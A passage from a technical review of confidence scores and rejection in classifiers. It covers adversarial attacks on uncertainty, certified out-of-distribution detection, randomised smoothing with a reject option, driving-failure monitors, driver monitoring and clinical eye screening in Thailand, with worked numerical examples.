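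After the attack, rejecting images at random would have worked better for all five networks than rejecting the least confident answers. A white-box attacker needed much smaller changes to the images. With changes limited to 0.005, little more than one brightness step, almost all of the 20% of answers in which EfficientNetB0 was most confident were wrong. The network gets 22% of images wrong in total, so most of its errors were now among its most confident answers.

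Averaging several predictions helped somewhat. For an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks, the AURC rose from 0.064 to between 0.291 and 0.381, depending on how similar the opponent's own models were to the ensemble, compared with 0.224 for random rejection. For VGG16 with Monte Carlo dropout, the AURC ended at 0.261, about the same as random.

The clearest result concerns SelectiveNet, a network that learns during training which inputs to reject. A version trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 77.8% of test images and misclassified 0.67% of those. Galil and El-Yaniv altered the images by at most 0.005 and kept the share of accepted images the same, and the error rate on accepted images rose to 8.29%. The error rate on all images was still 6.46%. Misclassified images that the network accepted made up 6.45% of all images (8.29% of 77.8%), so practically every error was now among the accepted images.

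An operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice any of this. The experiment assumes that the opponent knows the right answer for each image, which is harder to arrange on a large scale. It also fixes the coverage, whereas most systems fix the threshold. With a fixed threshold, the lower confidence on right answers would also cause many more rejections, which an operator might notice.

### Training on altered images

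The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered versions of its training images. This makes its answers harder to change, but Galil and El-Yaniv found it gave no significant protection against their attack on confidence. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) examined the effect on rejection more systematically. It compared six existing training methods and one of its own, EV-AT, using the same networks, the same four ways of varying the training images, and three random starts for each.

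The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 with the simplest variation of the training images. AutoAttack, a suite of attacks, altered the test images by at most 8/255. The formula of Traub and his co-authors splits AUGRC into the sum of a part that depends only on accuracy and a part that also depends on ranking. The last column gives the second part.

| Training method | Accuracy on altered images | AUROC | AUGRC | Part of AUGRC due to ranking |
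|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6% | 0.975 | 12.3% | 0.6 points |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 0.930 | 12.8% | 1.7 points |
| TRADES-AWP | 55.9% | 0.939 | 11.3% | 1.5 points |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 0.932 | 11.3% | 1.7 points |
| EV-AT | 55.4% | 0.970 | 10.7% | 0.7 points |

TRADES classified more of the altered images correctly than standard adversarial training did, but it ranked its errors so much worse that its AUGRC was higher. A developer who looked only at accuracy under attack would choose the method that lets more errors through. IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP had the lowest AUGRC of the six existing methods, because their higher accuracy made up for their worse ranking. Sournac and colleagues also describe these two as weak on AUGRC in this setting, but their figures don't support that.

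The ranking can get worse because the training loss rewards right answers on altered images but doesn't require wrong answers to be uncertain. TRADES and methods derived from it also train the network to give similar outputs for an image and its altered version. This may reduce the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, though the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause.

EV-AT trains an evidential model. Adding 1 to the evidence for a class gives a parameter α for that class. The probability of a class is its α divided by the sum of all the α's, and the rejection score is the entropy of these probabilities. The training loss has two parts:

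- The first rewards evidence for the right class on unaltered images and discourages evidence for the others.
- The second compares each training image with an altered version and penalises changes in the logarithm of each α.

Suppose the α's for an image are 90, 20 and 10, and an alteration reduces them to 9, 2 and 1. The probabilities stay at 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08, so a penalty on changes in probabilities would be zero. EV-AT penalizes changes in the logarithms of the α's, so its penalty is large, because each α has dropped by a factor of ten. This stricter penalty improved rejection in the EV-AT experiments, which isn't an obvious result, because the entropy score is the same for both sets of α's. Averaged over unaltered and altered images, AUGRC was 6.7% with the penalty on logarithms and 10.4% with a penalty on probabilities.

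Sournac and colleagues prove that if no logarithm changes by more than ρ, each probability changes by at most a factor of exp(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, a probability of 0.75 can't fall below 0.61. But training only encourages small changes on the training images, and the lemma gives no value of ρ for a new image. Even when the changes are small, a network that is confidently wrong about the original image will be confidently wrong about the altered one too.

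EV-AT had an average accuracy of 71.8% and an average AUGRC of 6.5%, compared with 70.3% and 7.7% for TRADES-AWP, the best existing compromise. These averages cover the four ways of varying the training images and both unaltered and altered images. Sournac and colleagues also measured how many altered images a system could accept at a risk of 5%. In one setting, EV-AT could accept more than any of the three older methods. TRADES-AWP could accept 26%, IKL-AT 23% and a third method 18%, so each had to reject about three-quarters of the altered images or more.

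EV-AT doesn't always do better. On CIFAR-100 with the simplest variation, it did worse than IKL-AT under attack, with an AUGRC of 26.3% against 24.6%. On CIFAR-10, when every method used entropy as its score and faced a different attack, PGD-100, EV-AT's lead over TRADES-AWP shrank to 0.3 percentage points in one setting (13.1% against 13.4%) and 0.1 in another (13.2% against 13.3%).

The choice of attack also matters more for rejection than for accuracy. PGD-100 causes fewer errors than AutoAttack, yet in one setting IKL-AT's AUGRC was 14.1% under PGD-100 and 12.1% under AutoAttack. Both attacks were designed to produce wrong answers, not to get past a quantifier. An opponent who targets the quantifier's score directly could raise the risk further, so these figures are best read as a lower limit on adversarial selective risk, the selective risk when an opponent chooses the alterations.

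### A bound on confidence around unfamiliar inputs

Tests can show only the effect of the worst alteration that somebody found. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, calculated an upper limit on a network's confidence that holds for every alteration within ε of an out-of-distribution image. Their method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range of values it could take, works out the resulting range for every unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the logits.

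Take a made-up network with two pixels, two classes and a single layer. The gap between the logits is 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1. For an unfamiliar image with both pixels at 0.5, the gap is zero and the confidence is 50%. Now let each pixel change by up to 0.1, so that both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The gap is largest when the pixel with the positive weight is at the top of its range and the other is at the bottom:

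4 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6

By the same reasoning, the smallest gap is −0.6. The confidence in either class is therefore at most 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)), or 64.6%. A system that requires 80% confidence will reject this image and all its allowed variants, without a search for the worst one. With more classes, the method computes an upper limit G for the gap between a class and each rival. The confidence in that class can't exceed 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−G) over the rivals).

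The limit is exact for one layer, but it can be loose for several. Suppose the same two pixels feed two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 0.2) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ + 0.2), and the gap is 5h₁ + 5h₂ − 2. Each unit can range from 0 to 0.4. The method treats the units separately, so it calculates a gap of up to 5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.4 − 2 = 2, which allows a confidence of 88.1%. But whenever one unit goes up, the other goes down by the same amount, so their sum is always 0.4, the gap is always zero, and the true confidence is always 50%.

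Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore included the limit in the training loss, so that training would lower it on unfamiliar images. They used 50 million small photographs as examples. For CIFAR-10, some photographs showed classes the network was supposed to recognise, so in the best version they applied the worst-case loss only to the easiest 80% of each batch.

The table shows how well confidence separated ordinary test images from out-of-distribution ones, measured by AUROC. Outlier exposure trains a network to be unsure of unfamiliar images, and ACET does the same for altered versions of them. "Attacked" is the AUROC under the strongest attacks tried, and "guaranteed" is a lower bound on the AUROC for any alteration within the limit.

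| Known and unfamiliar images | Method | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers and CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 1.000 | 0.625 | 0 |
| | GOOD | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ε = 0.01 | Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| | ACET | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| | GOOD, 80% version | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |

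A guarantee of zero means that the calculation proves nothing about the network, and an attack might still fail. For house numbers, GOOD's guarantee is close to its performance on unaltered images, with no loss of accuracy. For CIFAR-10, where the unfamiliar images resemble the known ones, the guarantee is below 0.5, so it doesn't rule out that an alteration of at most 0.01 could make the ranking worse than random. Applying the worst-case loss to every unfamiliar training image raised the guarantee to 0.542 but cut the AUROC on unaltered images to 0.700.

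ACET held up better than GOOD in the CIFAR-10 test, which might lead an engineer to prefer it, but the result depends on the attacks used. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) report that better-adapted attacks broke two previously published defences.

### A certified detector beside an ordinary classifier

The same paper removes GOOD's main practical drawback. Interval bounds become too loose in deep networks, so GOOD needs fairly shallow ones, and Meinke and colleagues put its accuracy of about 91% on CIFAR-10 far below the state of the art. Their system, ProoD, keeps an ordinary classifier of any design and adds a small detector that estimates the probability d that an input is familiar. Only the detector needs a certificate. With K classes and a classifier output s for a given class, the final confidence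 in that class is

d × s + (1 − d) / K.

Since s can't exceed 1, the confidence can't exceed d + (1 − d) / K, whatever an opponent does to the classifier. With ten classes, if interval bounds prove that d stays below 0.05 for every allowed alteration of an unfamiliar image, the confidence stays below 14.5%. The classifier's answers stay the same, as with Meinke and Hein's density models. Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss in accuracy or in the detection of unaltered unfamiliar images. A constraint on the detector's last layer also keeps confidence from growing as inputs move far from the training data.

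The detector also lowers confidence on familiar images. If d is 0.6 for an ordinary image and the classifier is 99% sure, the final confidence is 63%, and a system with an 80% threshold rejects a good answer. ProoD has an adjustable offset to counter this. An offset of 3 multiplies the odds that an input is familiar by about 20. This raises confidence on the ordinary image to 96%, but it also raises the limit for the unfamiliar image from 14.5% to 56%. The right offset depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which the designer may not know.

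GOOD and ProoD protect only against altered versions of unfamiliar images. Neither prevents an attacker from altering a picture of a pedestrian so that the classifier confidently labels it a cyclist. Meinke and colleagues deliberately excluded this case because making a classifier robust on familiar images usually lowers its accuracy.

### Smoothing with a reject option

Randomised smoothing does cover familiar images. The system adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. If that class gets a clear majority, a small change to the input can't change the answer, because the noise around the original and altered inputs largely overlaps. In *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024) let the classifier answer "uncertain" for any noisy copy whose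 uncertainty exceeds the threshold, and treated that answer as one more class.

They give two certified distances. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let Φ⁻¹ convert a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Within the first distance, the system keeps giving the same confident answer:

σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(share of the leading class) − Φ⁻¹(largest other share, including "uncertain"))

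Within the second distance, the system is supposed to give either the same answer or "uncertain", but never a different confident answer:

σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(share of the leading class plus "uncertain") − Φ⁻¹(share of the strongest rival class))

If σ is 0.25 and 80% of the noisy copies are labelled "pedestrian", 15% "uncertain" and 5% "cyclist", the first distance is 0.23 and the second is 0.41. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a Euclidean distance of 0.41 spread evenly over the image changes each number by about two brightness steps out of 255.

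The first guarantee follows from the original theorem on smoothing, but the second doesn't hold as stated. The proof shows that "pedestrian" and "uncertain" together keep a larger share than "cyclist". The system picks the largest single share, so it can still pick "cyclist" if the other two split the rest. Suppose the input is a single number, currently 0, and the classifier answers "pedestrian" below 0.21, "uncertain" from 0.21 to 0.41 and "cyclist" above 0.41. This gives the shares in the example. If an opponent moves the input to 0.375, which is inside the second distance, the shares become 26%, 30% and 44%, and the system confidently answers "cyclist".

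The published distance is valid again if the system accepts a class only when it gets more than half of the noisy copies, because no rival can reach that share within that distance. This stricter rule makes the system reject some inputs whose leading class has less than half.

Däubener and colleagues applied their method to existing networks without retraining them. For one smoothed network on CIFAR-10, the table gives the share of test images that the system classified correctly with a certified distance of at least the value shown.

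| Certified distance | Same confident answer | Same answer, no reject option | Same answer or "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.7% | 74.8% | 73.7% |
| 0.4 | 47.9% | 48.1% | 48.9% |
| 0.8 | 21.6% | 21.7% | 21.9% |

The reject option adds less than one percentage point here, so most of the protection comes from the smoothing. The gain was larger with another network and a different uncertainty score. The second distance was then 20.9% longer on average than the distance without rejection, which made confident mistakes harder to cause. But the first distance was 11.8% shorter, so an opponent could more easily push the system into "uncertain".

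The guarantee is also statistical, because the system can only estimate the shares. Däubener and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image for most networks and allowed a 0.1% chance that a stated distance is wrong. That is practical when preparing evidence for a safety case, but a car couldn't do it for every camera frame. A shorter procedure finds the answer with 1,000 copies but doesn't certify a distance, and even 1,000 is a lot for an on-board computer.

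### An operator who falsifies uncertainty

So far the opponent has been an outsider, but Rabanser's 2025 thesis considers an operator who misuses rejection. A lender might want to refuse loans to people from certain districts without doing so openly. It could alter its model to report low confidence for those applicants and tell them that the system was too uncertain to decide. The model's answers would be right as often as before, so an accuracy test would not detect the change.

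The remedy combines a calibration audit with verifiable inference. An independent auditor runs the model on reference cases with known outcomes and looks for groups in which the model is right far more often than its confidence suggests. Verifiable inference proves cryptographically that a reported confidence came from the model the operator committed to, without revealing the model. The audit needs this proof because the operator could otherwise show the auditor a well-calibrated model and use a different one for customers.

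Suppose that 500 of 10,000 reference applicants come from the targeted districts. The model classifies 95% of them correctly but reports 60% confidence, and it is perfectly calibrated for everyone else. The average gap between confidence and accuracy over all applicants is only 1.75 percentage points, which an auditor might accept. To see the problem, the auditor has to look separately at the applicants with 60% confidence. Even if that group also includes 500 applicants for whom 60% is the correct confidence, the model's accuracy on the group is 77.5%, and the gap of 17.5 points is easy to see.

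The audit can't detect a falsified group that is missing from the reference cases. It would also pass an operator who collected less data about some districts, because the model would really be less accurate there and its low confidence would be calibrated. Whether that is fair depends on the data and the fallback, not the uncertainty score.

### Certified distance and danger

A certificate applies to a given input and a stated distance from it. An engineer can certify 10,000 test images, but tomorrow's image of a new pedestrian will be far from all of them in pixel values. The system could compute a new certificate for that image, if time allows. That certificate would show that no alteration within the certified distance had changed the answer, but not that the answer was right.

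Proofs limited to small distances in pixel values also leave out most physical changes. A sticker that covers 5% of a CIFAR-10 image and changes each value beneath it by 0.5 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of about 6.2, fifteen times the 0.41 in the smoothing example. The change of 0.5 per value is also fifty times GOOD's limit for CIFAR-10, which is 0.01. Rain or a turned head can change an image even more. An engineer could in principle prove a bound for a different set of changes, such as all rotations up to ten degrees, but would first have to think of the change and describe it mathematically, and the proof would not cover other kinds of change.

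## Rejection in simulated driving, clinics and vehicles in service

A rejected input still needs an answer, and rejecting it prevents harm only if the fallback gives the right answer in time. In the worked example, the quantifier rejects 650 inputs, of which the classifier got 160 wrong. Suppose a person handles all 650 and gets a share q of them wrong. The system then makes 40 + 650q errors, compared with 200 for the classifier alone. The total is 105 if q is 10% but about 203 if q is 25%, so at the higher rate rejection does not reduce errors, even though the quantifier's own performance figures are the same in both cases.

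The break-even point is 160 / 650, or 24.6%, the share of rejected outputs that were wrong. A quantifier with more false rejections therefore needs a better fallback. The person may also do worse than usual on the rejected cases, because the images a classifier gets wrong are often poor ones.

Tests of the score alone can't supply q. Studies that include more of the system differ in what they can establish:

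| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | whether an alarm comes before a failure, including failures too dangerous to stage | whether real cameras, roads and people behave the same way |
| Recorded data | how many right and wrong outputs a monitor would have rejected | what the fallback would have done |
| Prospective study | what staff and patients do with live outputs | rare harms, and results at other sites |
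| Incident report | that a failure can happen, and how it came about | how often it happens |

### Steering networks in a simulator

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reports the most favourable result for driving. It tests whether uncertainty rises before a simulated car leaves the road. The car used DAVE-2, an Nvidia network that turns each front-camera image into a steering angle. It drove around closed tracks in the Udacity simulator at a constant 30 mph and only had to keep to its lane. The network was trained on more than 32,000 images, all from sunny weather.

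The test set contained 265 failures, all departures from the track. Some came from 21 laps in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, and others from 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow. The rest came from drives in sunshine by networks that researchers had deliberately made faulty, to imitate development mistakes such as inadequate training.

A steering angle is a number rather than a class, so the uncertainty score is the variance between the predictions of a deep ensemble or of repeated Monte Carlo dropout runs. Grewal and colleagues then set the alarm as follows:

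1. Compute the scores during normal sunny driving and keep the highest one in each short window of time.
2. Fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these values.
3. Choose the threshold that normal driving should exceed only rarely, for instance in 0.1% of windows.
4. Raise an alarm when the highest score in a window is above the threshold.

Setting the threshold requires no examples of failures, which is a real advantage for a system whose failures are rare. To compare methods they used the F3 score, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that were right, with recall R, the share of failures that had an alarm:

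F3 = 10 × P × R / (9 × P + R)

F3 is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall that gives recall nine times the weight of precision. The table gives F3 in per cent, averaged over the three groups of failures.

| Method | 1 second before failure | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100 | 99 | 84 | 94 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 96 | 94 | 85 | 92 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 96 | 93 | 80 | 90 |
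| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 81 | 79 | 69 | 76 |
| SelfOracle | 89 | 75 | 61 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 69 | 66 | 62 | 66 |

Two earlier monitors are SelfOracle, which measures how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the camera image, and ThirdEye, which uses maps of the image regions that influence the steering. SelfOracle averaged 92% in extreme weather but only 57% on the faulty networks, where the ensembles averaged at least 93%. SelfOracle probably did worse on the faulty networks because they failed on ordinary sunny images, which an autoencoder reconstructs well.

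An ensemble of five networks also took only 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor, while 32 runs of dropout took 13.6. This removes the common objection that ensembles need too much computation for use in cars, at least for a network as small as DAVE-2.

### Warning time

At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 metres per second. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 15 metres to stop, so an alarm one second before the failure is too late even for automatic brakes. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 20 metres before braking and needs the alarm at least 2.6 seconds ahead. Grewal and colleagues cite three seconds as sufficient warning, based on earlier work in the same simulator. The near-perfect scores at one second are therefore of little practical use, and the scores in the three-second column are the relevant ones.

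At three seconds, the ensemble of 50 missed 16% of failures on average. It missed none in extreme weather but 30% in the milder weather, probably because mild rain or fog looks more like the training images, so the networks still give similar outputs as they steer off the road. If so, the ensemble shares other detectors' weakness with unfamiliar inputs close to the training data. The misses in milder weather are a problem for a safety argument because cars drive in light rain far more often than in snow at night.

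Drivers need more warning at higher speeds. At 60 mph, the same driver travels 40 metres before braking and the same brakes take another 60 metres to stop the car, which together require a warning of 3.7 seconds. The experiment tested only one speed and warnings of up to three seconds.

### False alarms

The largest deep ensemble had a precision of 100% one and two seconds before failures, and Grewal and colleagues write in the abstract that deep ensembles detect most failures "without any false alarms". But they expect developers to use five or ten networks, because fifty may require too much computation. In extreme weather, these smaller ensembles had a precision of about 42%, so more than half of their alarms were false.

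False alarms barely lower F3. A monitor with 100% recall and 42% precision still has an F3 of about 87%. An alarm that never switches off also has 100% recall, and its F3 is 91% if half of the test windows come just before a failure. A high F3 is therefore weak evidence that a car would be usable with the monitor running.

The false-alarm rate in normal driving matters more to a passenger. The ensemble results used a threshold that normal driving exceeds in 0.1% of one-second windows, which means a false alarm about every 17 minutes. At 0.001%, the strictest setting tested, there would be one about every 28 hours. Ensembles did well at all the settings, so a threshold stricter than 0.1% may be feasible. The number of false alarms in the tests is less clear, because the paper describes them once as alarms on sunny laps and once as alarms in abnormal conditions.

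The results are somewhat optimistic for two reasons. Grewal and colleagues chose the best setting for each method from its performance on the test failures, whereas a carmaker has to choose before any failure. The failures also came from simulations recorded for earlier studies, and no alarm changed what the car did. The results support the claim that disagreement between networks often precedes a lane-keeping failure by two or three seconds. Grewal and colleagues leave to future work whether braking or a human driver would then have prevented the failure. In the study by Guerin and co-authors, the large loss of driving time appeared only when the monitor controlled the brake.

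### Adding the weather to the score

An ensemble that stays confident in light rain might do better if the system also used the fact that it was raining. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a way to include such information for a self-parking car. The method starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces its possible causes back to measurable conditions, including fog, darkness, a wet surface and speed. Each cause, along with the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout, becomes a variable in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. While driving, the car enters the current conditions into the network and computes how likely the detector is to work.

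A made-up calculation shows why the conditions matter. Suppose the detector is wrong on 2% of images in dry daylight and on 20% in heavy rain at night. Suppose also that 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones get a low uncertainty score, whatever the weather. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of error after a low score is

- in dry daylight, 0.02 × 0.4 / (0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.9) = 0.9%
- in heavy rain at night, 0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 10%.

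The same score corresponds to an eleven times higher risk in the rain, but a system with one fixed threshold makes the same decision whether or not it is raining.

The result is only as good as the probabilities in the tables. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance have experts supply the first values and then correct them with simulation data. They also learned limits for safe operation from simulation runs, but these limits need checking because two of the published rules conflict. One excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, while the other allows speeds above 56.64 km/h when there is little rain, with the same limits on light, fog and sun angle. Within those limits, a car at 60 km/h in light rain is therefore both excluded and allowed. They demonstrated the method in the driving simulator CARLA but reported no error or collision rates, so the study shows that a car can compute such a number while driving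 but not yet whether the number is right.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) measures how well conditions predict errors, using recorded road images. Its monitor groups images by weather, type of road, time of day, brightness and contrast, and learns in which groups an object detector tends to miss objects. The groups are "fuzzy", meaning that an image can belong partly to a group. The main advantage is that engineers can read the resulting rules. The monitor found ten groups and marked two as unreliable, one of which was very dark images of city streets on clear nights.

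Salvi and colleagues excluded both groups from the permitted driving conditions and tested the monitor on the remaining images. They used Guerin and colleagues' measures of safety gain and availability cost. A hazardous miss is a failure to detect a stopped car ahead.

| Monitor | Safety gain, all misses | Availability cost | Safety gain, hazardous misses | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
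| Random | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |

They conclude that the fuzzy monitor improves safety without reducing availability. The loss of availability was indeed small, but mostly because the monitor rejected so few images, about 3% in the test on all misses. Its safety gain in that test was 0.018, slightly better than the gain of about 0.013 expected from rejecting as many images at random. On hazardous misses the gain was zero, but that test had only about 11 missed cars among some 2,300 images, too few to judge any monitor that rejects 3% of its inputs.

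The safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but for all misses the sums range from 0.40 to 0.47, so small differences between monitors mean little.

A count of images can't give a crash rate in any case, because the crash rate depends on how long the misses last. In the car they describe, a tracking program keeps each object in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and a crash follows after five more misses. At ten images per second, those fourteen misses take 1.4 seconds. If a detector missed a stopped car in one image out of five, and the misses were independent, the probability of fourteen in a row would be about 1.6 in ten billion. But consecutive images are almost identical, and a detector that misses a car because of glare will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later.

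### Driver monitoring with unequal costs

Many cars hand control to the driver when the automated system's uncertainty is high, which works only if the driver can take over. In *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling*, Qiu, Chi and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that uses a cabin camera, heart rate and skin conductance to estimate whether the demands on the driver are low or high. Mistaking high demand for low is the dangerous error, because the car may then hand control to someone who is already overloaded.

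A second model, called a gate, estimates whether the classifier is right. Its inputs include the classifier's confidence and entropy, the quality of the heart-rate and skin signals, and any disagreement between the classifier and a camera-only version of it. Training gives dangerous errors extra weight. The threshold is chosen on a separate set of cases to maximise a total that rewards right answers and subtracts a large penalty for each dangerous error and smaller penalties for other errors, abstentions and delay. This is Chow's approach with more than two penalties.

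On recorded data, the gate accepted 84% of cases and reduced the share of high-demand cases accepted as low-demand from 17.4% to 5.3%. Abstaining equally often at random would have reduced it to 14.7%, and a threshold on confidence or entropy to 10.3%. A score trained on the costs therefore caught many dangerous errors that plain confidence missed, which is good evidence for including severity in training as well as evaluation.

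But the system also abstained on 12.7% of the high-demand cases. Qiu and colleagues add these to the dangerous errors and call the sum "unhandled":

| | Accepted as low | Abstained | Unhandled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 17.4% | 0% | 17.4% |
| With gate | 5.3% | 12.7% | 18.0% |

The gate hardly changed how many high-demand cases the system failed to recognise. It turned most of the silent failures into warnings, and the benefit depends on what follows the warning. The share left unprotected is 6.5% if the intervention protects nine drivers in ten, and 11.6% if half the drivers ignore it. The study had no drivers who could respond, so the results don't show which outcome is more likely.

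Another version of the gate left fewer cases unhandled, 11.0%, made up of 7.2% accepted as low and 3.8% abstentions. But it also labelled 131 of the 466 low-demand cases as high, compared with three for the classifier alone. A driver who gets that many unnecessary warnings may stop responding to the necessary ones.

The experiment also included a fallback, a vision-language model, which is a much larger network that processes images and text. It took 8.6 seconds per case, during which a car at 30 mph travels 115 metres. It also classified high demand as low in 21% of cases, more often than the small classifier it was meant to correct.

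Qiu and colleagues found that thresholds chosen on one set of people drifted when applied to others, especially for certain combinations of participant and scenario. They also found that guessing from the scenario alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.909, compared with 0.910 for the full classifier. The labels came from the scenarios, so part of the classifier's performance may reflect recognising the scenario instead of the driver's state.

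### Eye screening in Thailand

Clinics provide evidence about how people respond when a system rejects an input. Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage that can cause blindness if not treated early. Thailand aims to screen 60% of its roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes each year, but has only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images to a specialist, and the answer can take ten weeks. Google installed a system in 11 clinics to speed this up. It had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests and could in principle answer within ten minutes.

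For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system. They found a conflict between the image quality the system required and what clinics with few resources could achieve. MIT Technology Review's article on the study, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. It had been trained on high-quality images, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

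The system rejected images for poor quality, which is a cruder criterion than an estimated chance of error, but rejection would have the same consequences for patients under either criterion. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid leave. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs and were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye. Slow internet added to the delay, and one nurse said they had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a day.

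Nationally, sixty per cent of 4.5 million patients is 2.7 million a year. If the system rejected one patient in five, roughly 540,000 people would need a specialist. Each of the 200 specialists would see 2,700 of them a year, or about eleven every working day, on top of their other patients. The share of patients rejected may differ from the share of images rejected, since each patient has two eyes and a nurse can retake an image. The fieldwork took place in two provinces, Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, and lighting and connections may be better or worse elsewhere.

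Some rejected patients will not make the second journey to see a specialist, and accuracy on accepted images does not account for them. Suppose 1,000 people attend, 10% have the disease and the system rejects 200. If it misses 5% of the disease among the 800 it accepts, four people are wrongly reassured. Twenty of the rejected patients have the disease, and if 30% of them never reach the specialist, six people remain untreated. In this example the rejections do more harm than the missed cases, but a test of the classifier would count only the missed cases.

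A larger prospective study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients in the Thai national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its results and referral advice during the visit, and detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy. This is much stronger evidence than a test on stored images because it comes from the patients, cameras and staff of a working programme. The system's use led to the referral of 2,412 patients, or 31.5%. That figure combines retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it is not a rejection rate and can't be compared with the fifth of images in the fieldwork.

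For safety, regional specialists also read every image. This protected patients, but the study therefore could not show what happens when nobody checks the accepted outputs, or how much of the specialists' time the system would save. A commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists more efficient use of staff and more objective judgement of which images are ungradable among the questions the study left open. Google has since expanded its screening, and its *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* gives a total of more than 200,000 patients. This total shows that clinics can run the system, but judging the rejection rule would require knowing how many patients it rejected and what happened to them.

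After the fieldwork, Google's team considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and changing the model to cope with imperfect images. Either change would reduce the number of journeys, but it would also let through images that the system used to reject, and the accuracy measured with the old rule wouldn't apply to them.

### When the fallback is overloaded

The share q of rejected cases that the fallback gets wrong probably changes as the number of rejections grows. For example, *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes how an early alarm system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sent staff at Duke University's hospital so many pop-up alerts that they learned to dismiss them. Those alerts may have been right fairly often, but an unread alert leaves a patient with sepsis no better off than no alert. From 2016, researchers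 there developed a system that sent more targeted alerts to rapid-response nurses, who then informed the doctors.

The problem is worse for vehicles in service, because a single cause can make many of them reject inputs at once. Suppose a company runs 500 driverless cars, and each one stops to ask a remote operator for help once every two hours. A request takes two minutes, so on average about eight of the company's 15 operators are busy. Then fog comes in, and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. The 15 operators can answer 450 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer every 67 minutes on average. It drives for ten minutes and then waits for almost an hour. At any moment about 425 of the 500 cars are stopped in the road, where some may block an ambulance.

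Every one of those rejections may be justified. The city would still be full of stationary cars even if the quantifier had an excellent AUROC and no false rejections. An incident report would be good evidence that the fallback lacked capacity, but would provide little evidence about the quality of the score. There have to be enough operators to handle the highest plausible rate of rejection, which a benchmark average doesn't provide. The studies by Grewal, Bouchekir, Salvi, Qiu and their co-authors don't provide it either, because they all used simulators or recordings of one vehicle at a time.

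The limits of the fallback also affect the choice of threshold. In the worked example, the stricter threshold reduces missed errors from 40 to 10 but increases rejected inputs from 650 to 3,130. If the radiologist gets 10% of the rejected scans wrong, total errors rise from 105 to 323. The stricter threshold reduces the total only if the radiologist gets fewer than 1.2% wrong while reading almost five times as many scans.

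## Statistical guarantees and the data they need

A quantifier that lets 40 errors through in one test might let through 30 or 52 in the next, even when both tests draw inputs from the same source. A safety argument needs a figure that allows for this variation. Statisticians can compute one from labelled cases, provided future inputs come from the same source as those cases.

### An upper bound on selective risk

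The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled cases that nobody used to train the classifier or to design the score. These are the calibration cases.
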